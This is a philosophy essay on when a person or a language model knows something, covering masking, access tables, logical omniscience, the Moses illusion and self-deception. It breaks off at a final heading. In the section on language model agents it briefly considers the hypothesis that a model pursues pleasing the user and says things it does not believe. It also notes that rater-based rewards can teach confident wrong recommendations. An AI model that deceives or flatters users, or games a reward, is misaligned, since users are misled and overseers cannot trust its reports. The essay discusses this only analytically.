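In 1983 Christopher Peacocke described a body that looks and moves like a person's but has no brain. A radio in its head sends its sensory input to a computer on Mars, which sends back instructions for its muscles. The computer works from a huge list of what a typical person with a given history would do in each situation. The body would behave like Ada at the junction and on every other problem, but it is hard to believe that it knows anything.

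Ada doesn't know about the bridge because the remote computer produces her behaviour in much the same way as Block's table does. The distance to Mars doesn't matter, since if her own brain were there and controlled her body by radio, we could still say that she knew about the bridge. If a Martian operator decided on each movement instead, the operator would be the knower, not Ada.

An interpretationist can avoid the wrong result in both cases by requiring that suitable behaviour come from inner states with the right roles, as Lewis's view suggests. This seems sensible, though it means that behaviour alone no longer settles the matter. How well behaviour fits the attributed beliefs and desires is still important evidence. A system with limited memory can't store a separate answer for each of 10³⁰ problems. If it does well on problems drawn at random from so many, it must have a more compact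 way of producing its choices, and a state that combines with different desires would be one.

### From Shanahan's denial to language model agents

The early debate about language models concerned systems that did little except continue a text. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compared a man, Bob, with a simple question-answering program, BOT. Both correctly answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that somebody has asked him a question, and he can check his answer on a map or with someone else. The language model at BOT's core only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argued that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing "that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

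Shanahan distinguished the bare model from the whole system built around it, and thought it a mistake in principle to say that the bare model has beliefs. It made sense to him to speak of a whole system having beliefs, but he thought simple systems like BOT had none, partly because they could not check their words against anything outside themselves. He left open whether later systems might qualify. Some now meet at least part of his requirement, since a coding agent can run the program it has written, read the error message and correct the program.

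Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the *redescription fallacy*, the argument that a language model cannot reason because developers first train it to predict text, so predicting text is all it does. This argument ignores later training and confuses the goal of training with the methods a model may develop to reach it. Shanahan's point about "Burundi" is right in that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but this doesn't show that a system trained to predict words can have only one of them.

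Millière and Buckner also explain why language models are not literally machines like Block's. Models can memorise only some of the text they learn from, and they produce text that was not in it. A more careful sceptic could say that models succeed only on problems close enough to examples they were trained on, which would explain why small changes to a familiar puzzle sometimes lead a model to a wrong answer.

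Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think there is strong evidence that models have inner states that represent things in the world, but they are less sure that models have stable enough dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require.

They regard training as selection, because it keeps the settings that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. They argue that although mutations are random and adjustments in training are not, this makes no difference to whether the result has a function. They use the same idea to answer the objection that models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce statistical patterns in text. A model predicting the next word of a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics, so training on prediction could select for states that track the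 world.

Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They think that predicting text is, on the face of it, the wrong sort of task to give a model's states the function of representing the world rather than language. They report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training can supply that function, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss agents that break a programming task into steps, write code, test it and revise the plan when something fails. An interpretationist could naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user. But these agents get their goals from the user and start each session without memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour also reflects several layers of training and instructions, which may conflict.

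Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. Slight changes in the wording of a request can lead a model to behave very differently. A system that recommends the tunnel when asked one way and the bridge when asked another will score badly on fit if the problems include both wordings. They consider two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it.

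Both replies make the claim harder to test. If each conversation produces a new agent, we have to measure fit within one conversation, where there may be few choices to observe. If the goal is to please the user, we have to say beforehand what would please them, or almost any answer will count as suitable. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open.

It is also unclear whether the goals of such agents are desires. Millière and Buckner discuss Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. To have desires, on Butlin's view, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Most current systems do not qualify, because designers specify their goals.

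### Copying suitable choices or working them out

Models learn from text that contains many descriptions of people who knew something and acted on it. A model that continues a story about a driver who has just read that the bridge is closed will probably send her through the tunnel, because drivers in such stories usually avoid closed bridges. If the model has learned only this pattern, its choice is suitable because the choices that people wrote about were suitable. Other people's knowledge then explains why the choice is suitable, as it does for Block's table.

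But a model may also have learned to work out what a driver will do from what she knows and wants. This would help it predict what happens in stories unlike any in its training data. In both cases, training explains why the model's choices suit the facts more often than they would by chance. We can't tell from this which of the two the model has learned.

A knower and a copier can choose differently when the usual response to a fact is the wrong one. Suppose traffic makes the tunnel take 60 minutes, while the bridge route takes only 50 even when the bridge is closed. A driver in a hurry should then take the bridge route despite the queue. A model that had learned only that drivers avoid closed bridges would still choose the tunnel. One right answer would show little, because textbooks contain many similar problems. A model that kept choosing suitably as the times, aims and wording changed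 would be harder to explain as a copier.

Later training can affect a model's choices more directly. If a program rewards a model when a delivery arrives on time, the reward strengthens whatever led to the successful choice, even if nobody has written about a choice like it. That is closer to how Ada learned to rely on newspapers. But if the reward comes from raters who don't check the traffic, the model may learn to recommend the tunnel confidently on mornings when the bridge is open.

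## Knowing while distracted or unable to recall

Ada knows that the bridge is closed, but on her way to work she starts thinking about a meeting and drives past the turning for the tunnel. For the next few minutes she behaves just like a driver who didn't know about the closure. Yet if a friend phoned and asked how she was getting to work, she would realise her mistake and turn round. The friend's question contains no information about the bridge, so it seems that Ada knew about the closure all along. What did she have at the junction that an uninformed driver lacks?

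### Having knowledge and using it

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates distinguishes possessing something from having it on hand, as a man may own a cloak without wearing it. He then compares the mind to an aviary. Someone who has caught wild birds and keeps them there possesses them all, but he has none in his hand until he goes in and catches one again. Learning a fact is like the first hunt, and recalling it is like the second. Ada has learned the fact about the bridge but hasn't recalled it.

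Socrates introduces the aviary to explain a different mistake. Someone who knows the number twelve may still think that seven and five make eleven, because he reaches for the twelve and catches the eleven, as a man might grab a pigeon when he wanted a dove. But Socrates finds it absurd that having hold of a piece of knowledge should cause the mistake. Theaetetus suggests that the aviary may also contain pieces of ignorance. Socrates replies that the man would need some further knowledge to tell the two kinds apart, and he abandons the idea. His objection doesn't affect Ada, because she has not mistaken one piece of knowledge for another.

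In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book VII, chapter 3), Aristotle asks how people can do what they know to be bad. He separates having knowledge from using it, and adds that people who are asleep, mad or drunk have knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. What they say is poor evidence of whether they know. A drunk man can recite verses of Empedocles, just as beginners can string together the sentences of a science they don't yet know.

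Aristotle also points out that a person may use a general piece of knowledge but not the particular one needed to apply it. A man may know that dry food is good for everybody without having, or using, the knowledge that the food in front of him is dry. Ada's lapse could be like this, since she would have turned round if she had noticed which road she was on. Aristotle refers his readers to the natural scientists for how a drunk man gets his knowledge back, but he assumes that the man does so without being taught again.

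### Masking

Philosophers now often make the same point by comparing knowledge with fragility. A glass packed in polystyrene doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. The packing only stops the fragility from showing, which philosophers call *masking* the disposition. In the same way, the music and the meeting mask Ada's readiness to avoid the bridge. This explanation goes further than Cherniak's allowance that believers sometimes act inappropriately, because it identifies a cause of the lapse.

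But anyone can say this about any failure. Somebody could claim that a stone is fragile but something always masks its fragility, or that a driver who has never heard of the closure knows about it but his mood gets in the way. If every failure can count as masked, no behaviour can show that a person doesn't know something.

We can test the claim by saying beforehand what is interfering, and predicting that suitable behaviour will return when the interference stops, without the person learning anything new. In an invented example, 20 of 40 drivers have read the notice. While a gripping play is on the radio, 6 of these informed drivers take the tunnel, as do 2 of the other 20. When the play ends before the junction, 18 of the informed drivers take the tunnel, but still only 2 of the others. These results would be good evidence that the play had masked something in the informed drivers. If the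 end of the play had made no difference to them, we would have to conclude that they had forgotten the notice, never taken it in, or had some other reason for taking the bridge.

The reminder must not contain the answer. "How are you getting to work?" is a fair prompt, but "Isn't the bridge closed?" would inform a driver who had never heard about the closure. Hints such as "Have you read the local news?" fall in between, because they might help Ada remember but might also lead an uninformed driver to look it up. When somebody recovers a fact only after several such hints, it may be impossible to tell how much they remembered and how much they worked out.

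A person's reaction to the mistake is also evidence. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend who was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the electricity. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and tried to switch on the computer. When nothing happens in a case like this, the person may slap their forehead and look round to see whether anyone noticed. Someone who didn't know that the computer needed mains electricity would be puzzled instead. But embarrassment is weaker evidence than recovery, since people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they knew something all along.

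Distraction is only one possible explanation when someone's words and actions don't match. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, considers an agent who prefers not to get wet, says that it is raining, and goes out without her umbrella. She may be irrational, deceiving her listener, or unfamiliar with the language, and Parikh thinks we have to weigh the evidence to decide which. For Ada, the evidence would include whether she took the tunnel on mornings when she was paying attention.

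Whether someone still knows is less clear when the lapses never stop. Ada might drive up to the barriers at the closed bridge every morning for a month, even though she would have remembered the closure each time if somebody had asked. A glass that stays packed for ever is still fragile, so by analogy she knows the whole time. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends a more demanding view of belief. On that view, if people sincerely say that women are as capable of academic brilliance as men, but don't generally react to women accordingly, it isn't quite right to say that they fully believe it. Ada's month of detours would likewise count against her believing that the bridge is closed, though one lapse on Tuesday would hardly matter.

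Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, suggests looking at what goes into a person's deliberation rather than what comes out. To believe something, roughly, is to be willing to use it as a starting point when working out what to do. Ada isn't working anything out as she passes the junction, so her drive is little evidence of her starting points. Egan's friend is a harder case, because the friend did make a plan but didn't account for the power cut.

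### Access tables

Cases like the power cut lead Egan to argue for fragmentation, the view that a person's information is available for some purposes and not for others. Standard theories describe what a person believes with one set of open possibilities, or one assignment of probabilities, and use it to explain everything they do. They struggle to explain Egan's example of Lucille. Asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know. Asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both answers depend on the same information, but a high probability for "Gretl" explains only the second answer, and a low one only the first.

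Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare this with a telephone directory. An ordinary directory and one sorted by number contain the same entries, but only the second lets a reader quickly find who has the number 545-3899. They propose describing a person with an *access table*, in which each row lists a choice situation and the information the person can use immediately in it. They predict that the person will do whatever best serves their desires given the information in the row for their current situation.

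We can fill in a table for Ada with the driving times from the earlier example. In the last row, she has only her ordinary expectation of a 10% chance that the bridge is closed.

| Ada's situation | What she can use at once | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about the bridge | The bridge is closed | Answers "closed" |
| She plans a route at home | The bridge is closed | Chooses the tunnel (30 minutes against 50) |
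| She drives by habit, thinking of something else | A 10% chance of closure | Takes the bridge (23 minutes on average against 30) |

Each choice is sensible given the information in its own row, but no single set of beliefs would explain all three. The table is also more informative than saying that Ada is in two minds about the bridge, which would be equally true of someone who avoided the bridge by habit but, when asked, said it was open.

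Elga and Rayo suggest that we should credit someone with a belief when their table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. Ada's table does this for the belief that the bridge is closed, since she answers questions and makes plans correctly. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes something if it appears in at least one row, though David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge. One row can support a claim while another supports its opposite, so under this rule Ada would be sure that the bridge was closed and also 90% confident that it was open. Requiring the information to appear in every row would be too strict, since one absent-minded drive would then mean that she didn't believe the bridge was closed.

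A patient with brain damage is at the other extreme. She could not say the angle of a slot, or turn a card to match it, but she posted the card through the slot without error. Her information about the angle was available for that one action and almost nothing else, which makes it more like the tacit states that store a speaker's grammar than like Ada's knowledge of the bridge.

The last row of Ada's table may be misleading, though. In it, she chooses the bridge because closures are rare, but she may not be choosing at all. Elga and Rayo accept that access tables may not suit behaviour that has no natural explanation in terms of reasons. If Ada's hands simply follow a routine, it is enough to say that the routine masked her knowledge. The table is more useful for Egan's friend, who went upstairs for a reason.

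### Logical omniscience

Fragmentation was partly an answer to the older problem of *logical omniscience*. If knowing something means that it is true in every possibility one's information leaves open, then people know everything that follows from what they know, because a conclusion is true in every possibility where its premises are true.

People miss even simple consequences of what they know. Parikh quotes a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Kahneman says that almost everyone is at first inclined to answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan, though presumably they all knew enough arithmetic to check their answers.

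Without a requirement that beliefs be logically consistent, a person could count as rational while thinking it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why it is hard to limit the requirement to obvious inferences. Suppose A obviously implies B, B obviously implies C, and so on through a hundred steps to Z. A person who gets each step right gives B at least as much probability as A, C at least as much as B, and so on. They must therefore give Z at least as much probability as A, even if hardly anyone could see that A implies Z.

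Elga and Rayo solve this by spreading a person's logical competence over the rows of the table. In any situation, people need to get right only the obvious connections between the sentences they are attending to. Their example is Dr Watson, who can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. In words, the sentence is "It is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny; and it is not both windy and sunny; and it is sunny and windy, or it is windy."

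The bet is worth taking if the sentence has more than a 5% chance of being true, and at first glance it might. Watson decides to think before betting. He sees that the first part amounts to "it is sunny" and the last part to "it is windy". The middle part rules out both together, so the sentence can't be true, and he refuses the bet. He has received no news about the weather. Each step made a little more logical information available to him, and on this model he kept it for the next step.

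The same account explains why Ada might know that the bridge is closed and that her colleague's bus crosses it, yet fail to realise that the colleague will be late. She has never considered the two facts together.

A chess example from Schwarz (2004) is harder to explain this way. The rules and the position can logically imply that one move is better than another, but a bad player may still choose the worse one. If people miss a consequence only because its premises are in separate compartments, the player must have failed to bring the rules and the position together. That seems false, because he was looking at the board and following the rules. Elga and Rayo could reply that, besides having both facts in the same row, he needs to attend to the particular sequence of moves that shows which move is better.

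Robert Stalnaker combined fragmentation with the idea that knowledge of logic and mathematics is really knowledge about what sentences mean. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that even if both parts are plausible, the combination doesn't solve the problem. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which is based on how the mind processes representations. This second approach seems to fit the chess player better, because he has all the information he needs in one place but hasn't done the calculation.

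### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments are not psychologically real and that theories using them explain very little. Memory research shows that a person's ability to retrieve a fact depends on how recently and how often they have used it and on which cues are present. Someone may fail to name the capital of Oregon but succeed after seeing the letters "Sal". Two facts stored in the same memory system can need quite different cues. So even if psychologists find real divisions in memory, these won't match the fragments that philosophers need.

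Norby then considers the rule that a person will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. He can find no meaning for "active" except that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding what the person does. The rule then means only that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it. We could make it informative by adding what psychologists have discovered about cues and practice, but then the predictions would come from those discoveries, and we would not need to mention fragments.

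A weaker rule would be that people act on their beliefs in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of acceptance, which Gao distinguishes from belief. If you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may accept the description to keep the conversation moving, though I know his tooth isn't gold.

Elga and Rayo say that their tables are neutral about how the mind stores information. They accept that a table would explain nothing if its rows were too specific, such as "Tuesday at 8.14, at the junction". The rows should be fine enough to account for most of what the person does, and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This seems a fair answer to the objection that the tables are trivial. For the last row of Ada's table, "When she is on a familiar road and thinking about something else" is a better label than "When she isn't using the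 information", which would be useless. An observer can tell when the first label applies without knowing what she will do, and it also suggests that she will forget to stop at the dry cleaner's.

Elga and Rayo can also distinguish belief from acceptance by the number of situations each affects. Accepting talk of the gold tooth affects one conversation, whereas believing it would affect many situations. They don't say how many are enough for belief.

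Norby still seems right that the explanation comes from findings about attention and memory, and that an access table is mainly a convenient way of recording them. But this matters less for deciding what Ada knows, because we can find out in which situations she can use the information whether or not her mind contains anything like a fragment.

### The Moses illusion

In a 1981 experiment, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About four in five answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's and had been asked to point out questions with something wrong in them. The mistake depends on the two names having a good deal in common, and hardly anyone makes it when the question is about Nixon instead.

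People who make this mistake meet the main test for masking, because they can say who built the ark when asked directly, in a question that doesn't contain the answer. Unlike Ada, they are paying attention to the subject, but they seem to check the question only roughly against what they remember, and "Moses" is close enough to pass. So knowledge can fail to show without any outside distraction.

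Repetition can have a similar effect. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues asked people to rate how true statements were, including the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. People gave false statements higher ratings when they had seen them before, even when a later test showed that they knew the right answer. Someone who relied only on the ratings would have underestimated how many people knew that the skirt is called a kilt.

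### Knowing without believing

In these studies people knew something but didn't use it. In Radford's example, a quiz contestant called Albert (Jean in Radford's own paper) gave the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death but thought he was guessing. The philosopher David Armstrong said the case wasn't clear enough to test a theory on, and Radford replied that perhaps it was.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried to break this stalemate by asking people who were not philosophers. They offered passers-by on the University of Wisconsin–Madison campus a candy bar for answering a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether they believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

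In the first story, Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times, but panics when the teacher says there is only a minute left. She can't recall the date, so she guesses and writes "1603", which is right. In the second, which is very like Ada's, Ben has read an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He leaves early to go round it, but he is enjoying his music and drives past the turning. In the third, Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that her athletic students are as capable as the others and says so openly, but she still treats them as less intelligent. In the fourth, Jamie has just watched a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps. She knows the film is unrealistic, but she shouts when her friend turns on the tap. In the fifth, Tim has seen plenty of evidence that his wife is having an affair. He insists that she would never cheat, but he gets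 anxious when she comes home late.

| Character | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, the unconfident examinee | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, the absent-minded driver | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, the prejudiced professor | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie, the frightened film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Tim, the self-deceived husband | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The gap between knowledge and belief was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie, but not for Ben. Twenty of 30 people said that Ben knew the bridge was closed and 15 of 30 said that he believed it, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in five. Most people seem to think that a distracted driver still knows, but a third of those asked denied that Ben did.

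It seems unlikely that people deny that Kate believes the date only because "knows" would be the better word. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested a version in which she writes "1613", which is wrong, so "knows" no longer fits. Only 27% said that she believed it. When they asked about "thinks" instead of "believes", 77% said yes for Kate, perhaps because people took "thinks" to mean "suspects". For Ben, Juliet and Jamie together, 39% said yes, close to the 34% for "believes". They also asked 40 other people directly whether someone can know a thing without believing it, and 21 said yes.

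Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that knowing is a capacity to get something right, whereas believing is a tendency to act and think in a certain way. A juggler can have the capacity to keep six balls in the air and still drop them most of the time. Ben has the capacity to recall the closure, but he shows little tendency to do so on this drive. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take all five examples to be clear cases of knowledge and borderline cases of belief. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four further studies and also conclude that philosophers shouldn't simply assume that knowledge requires belief.

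David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in 2013 that the unconfident examinee does believe the date. They distinguish *occurrent* belief, which is in a person's mind at the moment, from *dispositional* belief, which a person has even when thinking about something else. Ada has dispositional beliefs about the bridge while she is asleep. Rose and Schaffer argue that only dispositional belief matters for knowledge, and that the original question led people to think of occurrent belief. When they reworded the question to ask about dispositional belief, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief. It is hard to tell how much the new wording clarified what people already thought and how much it influenced their answers.

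The two sides disagree less about Ada and Ben than they seem to. Both sides accept that the driver has retained the information and could use it if reminded. They disagree about whether that is enough for belief, which is partly a question about what "belief" means. Juliet's case is different because no reminder seems to change how she treats her students. Calling her belief dispositional doesn't explain why so few of her dispositions fit it.

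Kate's case also depends on how she arrived at "1603". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that her revision produced the answer in the right sort of way. If she had really picked a year at random, she would have been right by luck, even though she had learned the date earlier. She might still have known it, but her answer would not be evidence that she did.

### Irrelevant text and language models

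Irrelevant text in the input can also make language models fail on questions that they otherwise answer correctly. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models they tested made many more mistakes. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. When the document was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no documents.

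Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used subtler additions in 2024. In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted the five. Additions like this lowered the accuracy of every model they tried, by up to about 65%.

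In 2025, irrelevant text could still mislead more recent models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They had searched for sentences with this effect, so ordinary irrelevant text is probably less harmful. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models to count a couple of pieces of fruit in a question padded with irrelevant probabilities. The Claude models they tested became more distracted as their reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning therefore does not always remove the problem, though systems released since then may do better.

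The models may have been distracted, or they may never have known how to solve the problems. Removing the irrelevant text usually restores the right answer, as we would expect if the text had been masking knowledge. This is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can run the same model from the same starting state with and without the extra sentence, whereas Ada can't go through Tuesday morning twice. But recovery doesn't show that a model knew how to solve the problem, because we also need to know how it got the right answers. Most school problems contain only numbers that matter, so a model that had learned to use every number it found would do well on them and go wrong on the problem with the small kiwis. In that case, the extra sentence would reveal a lack of understanding that the ordinary problems had hidden.

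The remark about cats contains no number, so a habit of using every number can't explain its effect. Shi and colleagues also found that models did better when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant information. Like the friend's phone call, this instruction is a fair reminder because it doesn't reveal which sentence is irrelevant or what the answer is. A model that recovers after such a reminder probably had what it needed to solve the problem, while one that still makes mistakes like subtracting the small kiwis in problem after problem probably didn't.

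To test whether a model knows a single fact, a researcher could put the notice about the bridge in the middle of fifty pages of other local news and ask the model to plan a drive to work. Suppose the model sends the driver over the bridge. The researcher could then repeat the request with a general reminder to check the news for anything that affects the journey. If the model now chooses the tunnel, the other pages were probably masking information that it could use. If it still chooses the bridge, but answers "closed" when asked about the bridge by name, its access table has a gap like the one in Ada's last row. Unlike Ada's gap, which closes when she starts to think about her route, the model's would remain even though planning the route was its task.

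## Knowing while deceiving oneself

Suppose a man's wife has been having an affair for two years. He has overheard her telling someone on the phone that she loves him, and has found a bill for a dinner he didn't eat. A friend has mentioned seeing her car in Mill Street on Thursday evenings. The husband tells anyone who asks that she would never be unfaithful, and he seems to mean it. But on Thursdays he takes a longer route home that avoids Mill Street, and says he does so because the traffic is lighter.

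His denial and his detour are conflicting evidence about whether he knows of the affair. Ada's actions also conflicted with her words when she drove towards the closed bridge, but she could just as easily have forgotten something unrelated, such as the dry cleaner's. The husband's failures all concern one subject and spare him the same pain. Reminders don't help him. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel told passers-by a story about Tim, a self-deceived husband whose wife confesses. Tim loudly insists that she is joking, and she agrees.

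Perhaps the husband's wish for a faithful wife masks his knowledge, as the meeting masked Ada's. If so, the knowledge should show once the wish is gone. Suppose he falls in love with someone else, no longer minds what his wife does, and now says that she is having an affair. He may have known all along, or he may be looking at the old evidence fairly for the first time. The second explanation is unlikely in Ada's case, because she had already drawn her conclusion on Monday evening.

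### Deceiver and deceived

Deceiving someone usually means getting them to believe something that you know is false. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) describes two puzzles that arise if self-deception works the same way. The *static* puzzle is that the husband, as deceiver, would have to believe that the affair is happening and, as deceived, disbelieve it. The *dynamic* puzzle is that he would have to carry out a plan to fool himself without seeing through it. The philosopher Mary Haight concluded that literal self-deception is impossible.

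Such a plan can work if it takes long enough. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class today, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. By then he has forgotten the truth, so he never believes both things at once. But the husband denies the affair and drives round Mill Street in the same week, and he isn't aware of having any plan.

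Philosophers disagree about what he believes. To see how their accounts differ in practice, suppose the couple want to buy a house, and the husband must pay a deposit that he will lose if the marriage ends. Will he pay it?

### Believing both

Donald Davidson held that such a husband believes both that his wife is having an affair and that she isn't. Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception* quotes the conditions Davidson set out in 1985. The husband's evidence leads him to believe that an affair is more likely than not. This belief motivates him to make himself believe the opposite, and he acts with that intention, even if all he does is deliberately turn away from the evidence. His original belief persists alongside the new one.

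Davidson could say this because someone can hold two contradictory beliefs without combining them into one. The husband never thinks "she is having an affair and she isn't", because he keeps the two beliefs apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson described such a mind as "not wholly integrated" but denied that its parts were separate agents. His account resembles fragmentation, except that the husband has a motive for keeping the fragments apart.

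David Pears divided the mind more sharply. He proposed that a subsystem forms around the wish for the irrational belief and acts as a separate agent that wants the rest of the person to be deceived. Mark Johnston asked why a subsystem would want this deception. Pears's proposal also makes it unclear whether the husband himself knows about the affair. If a separate agent inside him chooses his route, that agent seems to be the one who knows, much as a Martian controlling a body by radio would be.

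On Davidson's account, the husband seems to know about the affair, because his belief in it is true and based on good evidence. We should expect behaviour that suits each belief, so he might avoid Mill Street because of one and pay the deposit because of the other. But the account doesn't let us predict which belief will guide which choice, so Davidson could also explain a refusal to pay.

### Knowing but not admitting it

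Robert Audi thinks the husband has only one of these beliefs. He unconsciously knows that his wife is having an affair, and he doesn't believe that she is faithful. But he is disposed to say sincerely that she is, because he wants it to be true. Other philosophers, including Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, explain his sincerity by saying that he has a false belief about himself. In their view, he thinks he believes that she is faithful, and he reports this honestly.

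If Audi is right, the husband will say things that fit his denial but mostly act in line with what he knows. He will find an excuse not to pay the deposit, perhaps that the roof looks doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports Kevin Lynch's objection that such people hardly seem deceived, since they have the facts right. They seem more like people who avoid thinking about something they believe, which another philosopher has called escapism.

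Kent Bach's account centres on this avoidance. His self-deceiver believes the unwelcome truth but persistently resists recognising it consciously. In Rose and Schaffer's terms, the self-deceiver has the dispositional belief but keeps the occurrent thought away. Ada also knew about the bridge without thinking of it, but she was merely distracted, whereas the husband avoids the thought because it hurts.

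Bach's account predicts that he will avoid anything that might bring up the subject. He will switch off a film about adultery and keep postponing the meeting about the deposit, because he can't decide whether to pay without considering how long the marriage will last. When he has nothing to distract him, the thought should return. Tim behaves rather like this. When he answers the telephone and nobody speaks, he wonders whether the caller was a lover of his wife's, then immediately dismisses the idea as ridiculous.

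### Judging the evidence unfairly

Mele argues that most self-deceivers have no hidden true belief. His example is Sam, whose wife Sally has begun coming home late about twice a week. A close friend tells Sam that Sally has been seen with a Mr Jones at a theatre and a bar. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so these public outings show that she isn't having one. His wish that Sally be faithful affects how he weighs each piece of evidence as it arrives, so he never forms a belief that she is unfaithful and then talks himself out of it.

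Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that their motives have biased.
3. This treatment causes the belief in the normal way.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite conclusion better.

Sam already trusted Sally, so strictly he is self-deceived in *keeping* a belief, but Mele explains his case similarly.

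Mele supports this with an experiment that Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not at risk, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light consumers. When the article described a milder risk, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have read the alarming version more critically, or less carefully. We can explain the results without supposing that any of them first believed the article and then hid that belief from herself.

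A wish doesn't always have this effect. William Talbott points out that a driver who hears frightening noises from the brakes on a steep road wants them to be working, but is unlikely to persuade himself that they are. Talbott and others conclude that people deceive themselves only when they intend, perhaps unconsciously, to bias their thinking. Mele's later answer relies on psychological research by James Friedrich and by Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, according to which people testing a hypothesis demand more evidence for whichever conclusion would be worse to accept wrongly.

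For example, suppose Sam feels that wrongly believing in an affair would be nine times as bad as wrongly believing that Sally is faithful. If the probability of an affair is *p*, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from believing in it and *p* from believing she is faithful. The first is smaller only when *p* is above 0.9, so evidence that makes an affair 80% likely won't convince him. For a jealous man who dreads being made a fool above all, the ratio might be reversed. He would then believe in an affair at any probability above 10%, even though he doesn't want it to be true. Similarly, the driver needs little evidence to believe that his brakes have failed, because wrongly trusting them could kill him.

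This helps Mele answer Ariela Lazar's 1997 objection that accounts based on a desire to believe can't explain irrational jealousy. The explanation is still incomplete. José Luis Bermúdez replies that two people may stand to lose as much by being wrong, yet only one of them may deceive himself.

On Mele's account, Sam doesn't know about the affair because he doesn't believe it is happening, though he has evidence that would give him knowledge if he drew the right conclusion from it. Mele explains why a man like Sam would avoid Mill Street by saying that a person can believe his wife is faithful while suspecting that he may be wrong. His avoidance need not be an attempt to deceive himself. Mele gives the example of Beth, a girl whose father has died and who lingers over photographs of the two of them playing because other memories are painful. She may end up wrongly believing that he loved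 her more than anyone else, even though she was only trying to comfort herself.

A short detour is worth taking even on a slight suspicion, so taking one is weak evidence of knowledge, just as Ada's taking the tunnel didn't show that she was certain about the bridge. If Mele's account is right, the husband's behaviour will depend on the stakes, and he will pay a £500 deposit without much worry but hesitate over £50,000.

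Dennis Krebs, J'Anne Ward and Tim Racine, who commented on Mele's article, asked how far Sam's suspicion is from a belief. They also pointed out that even if a man could have acted as he did without contradictory beliefs, he may still have had them. Mele accepts that such beliefs are possible, but claims we have no reason to attribute them to ordinary self-deceivers when a simpler explanation works as well. He seems right about the husband who only denies the affair and takes a slightly longer way home.

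### Neither quite believing nor disbelieving

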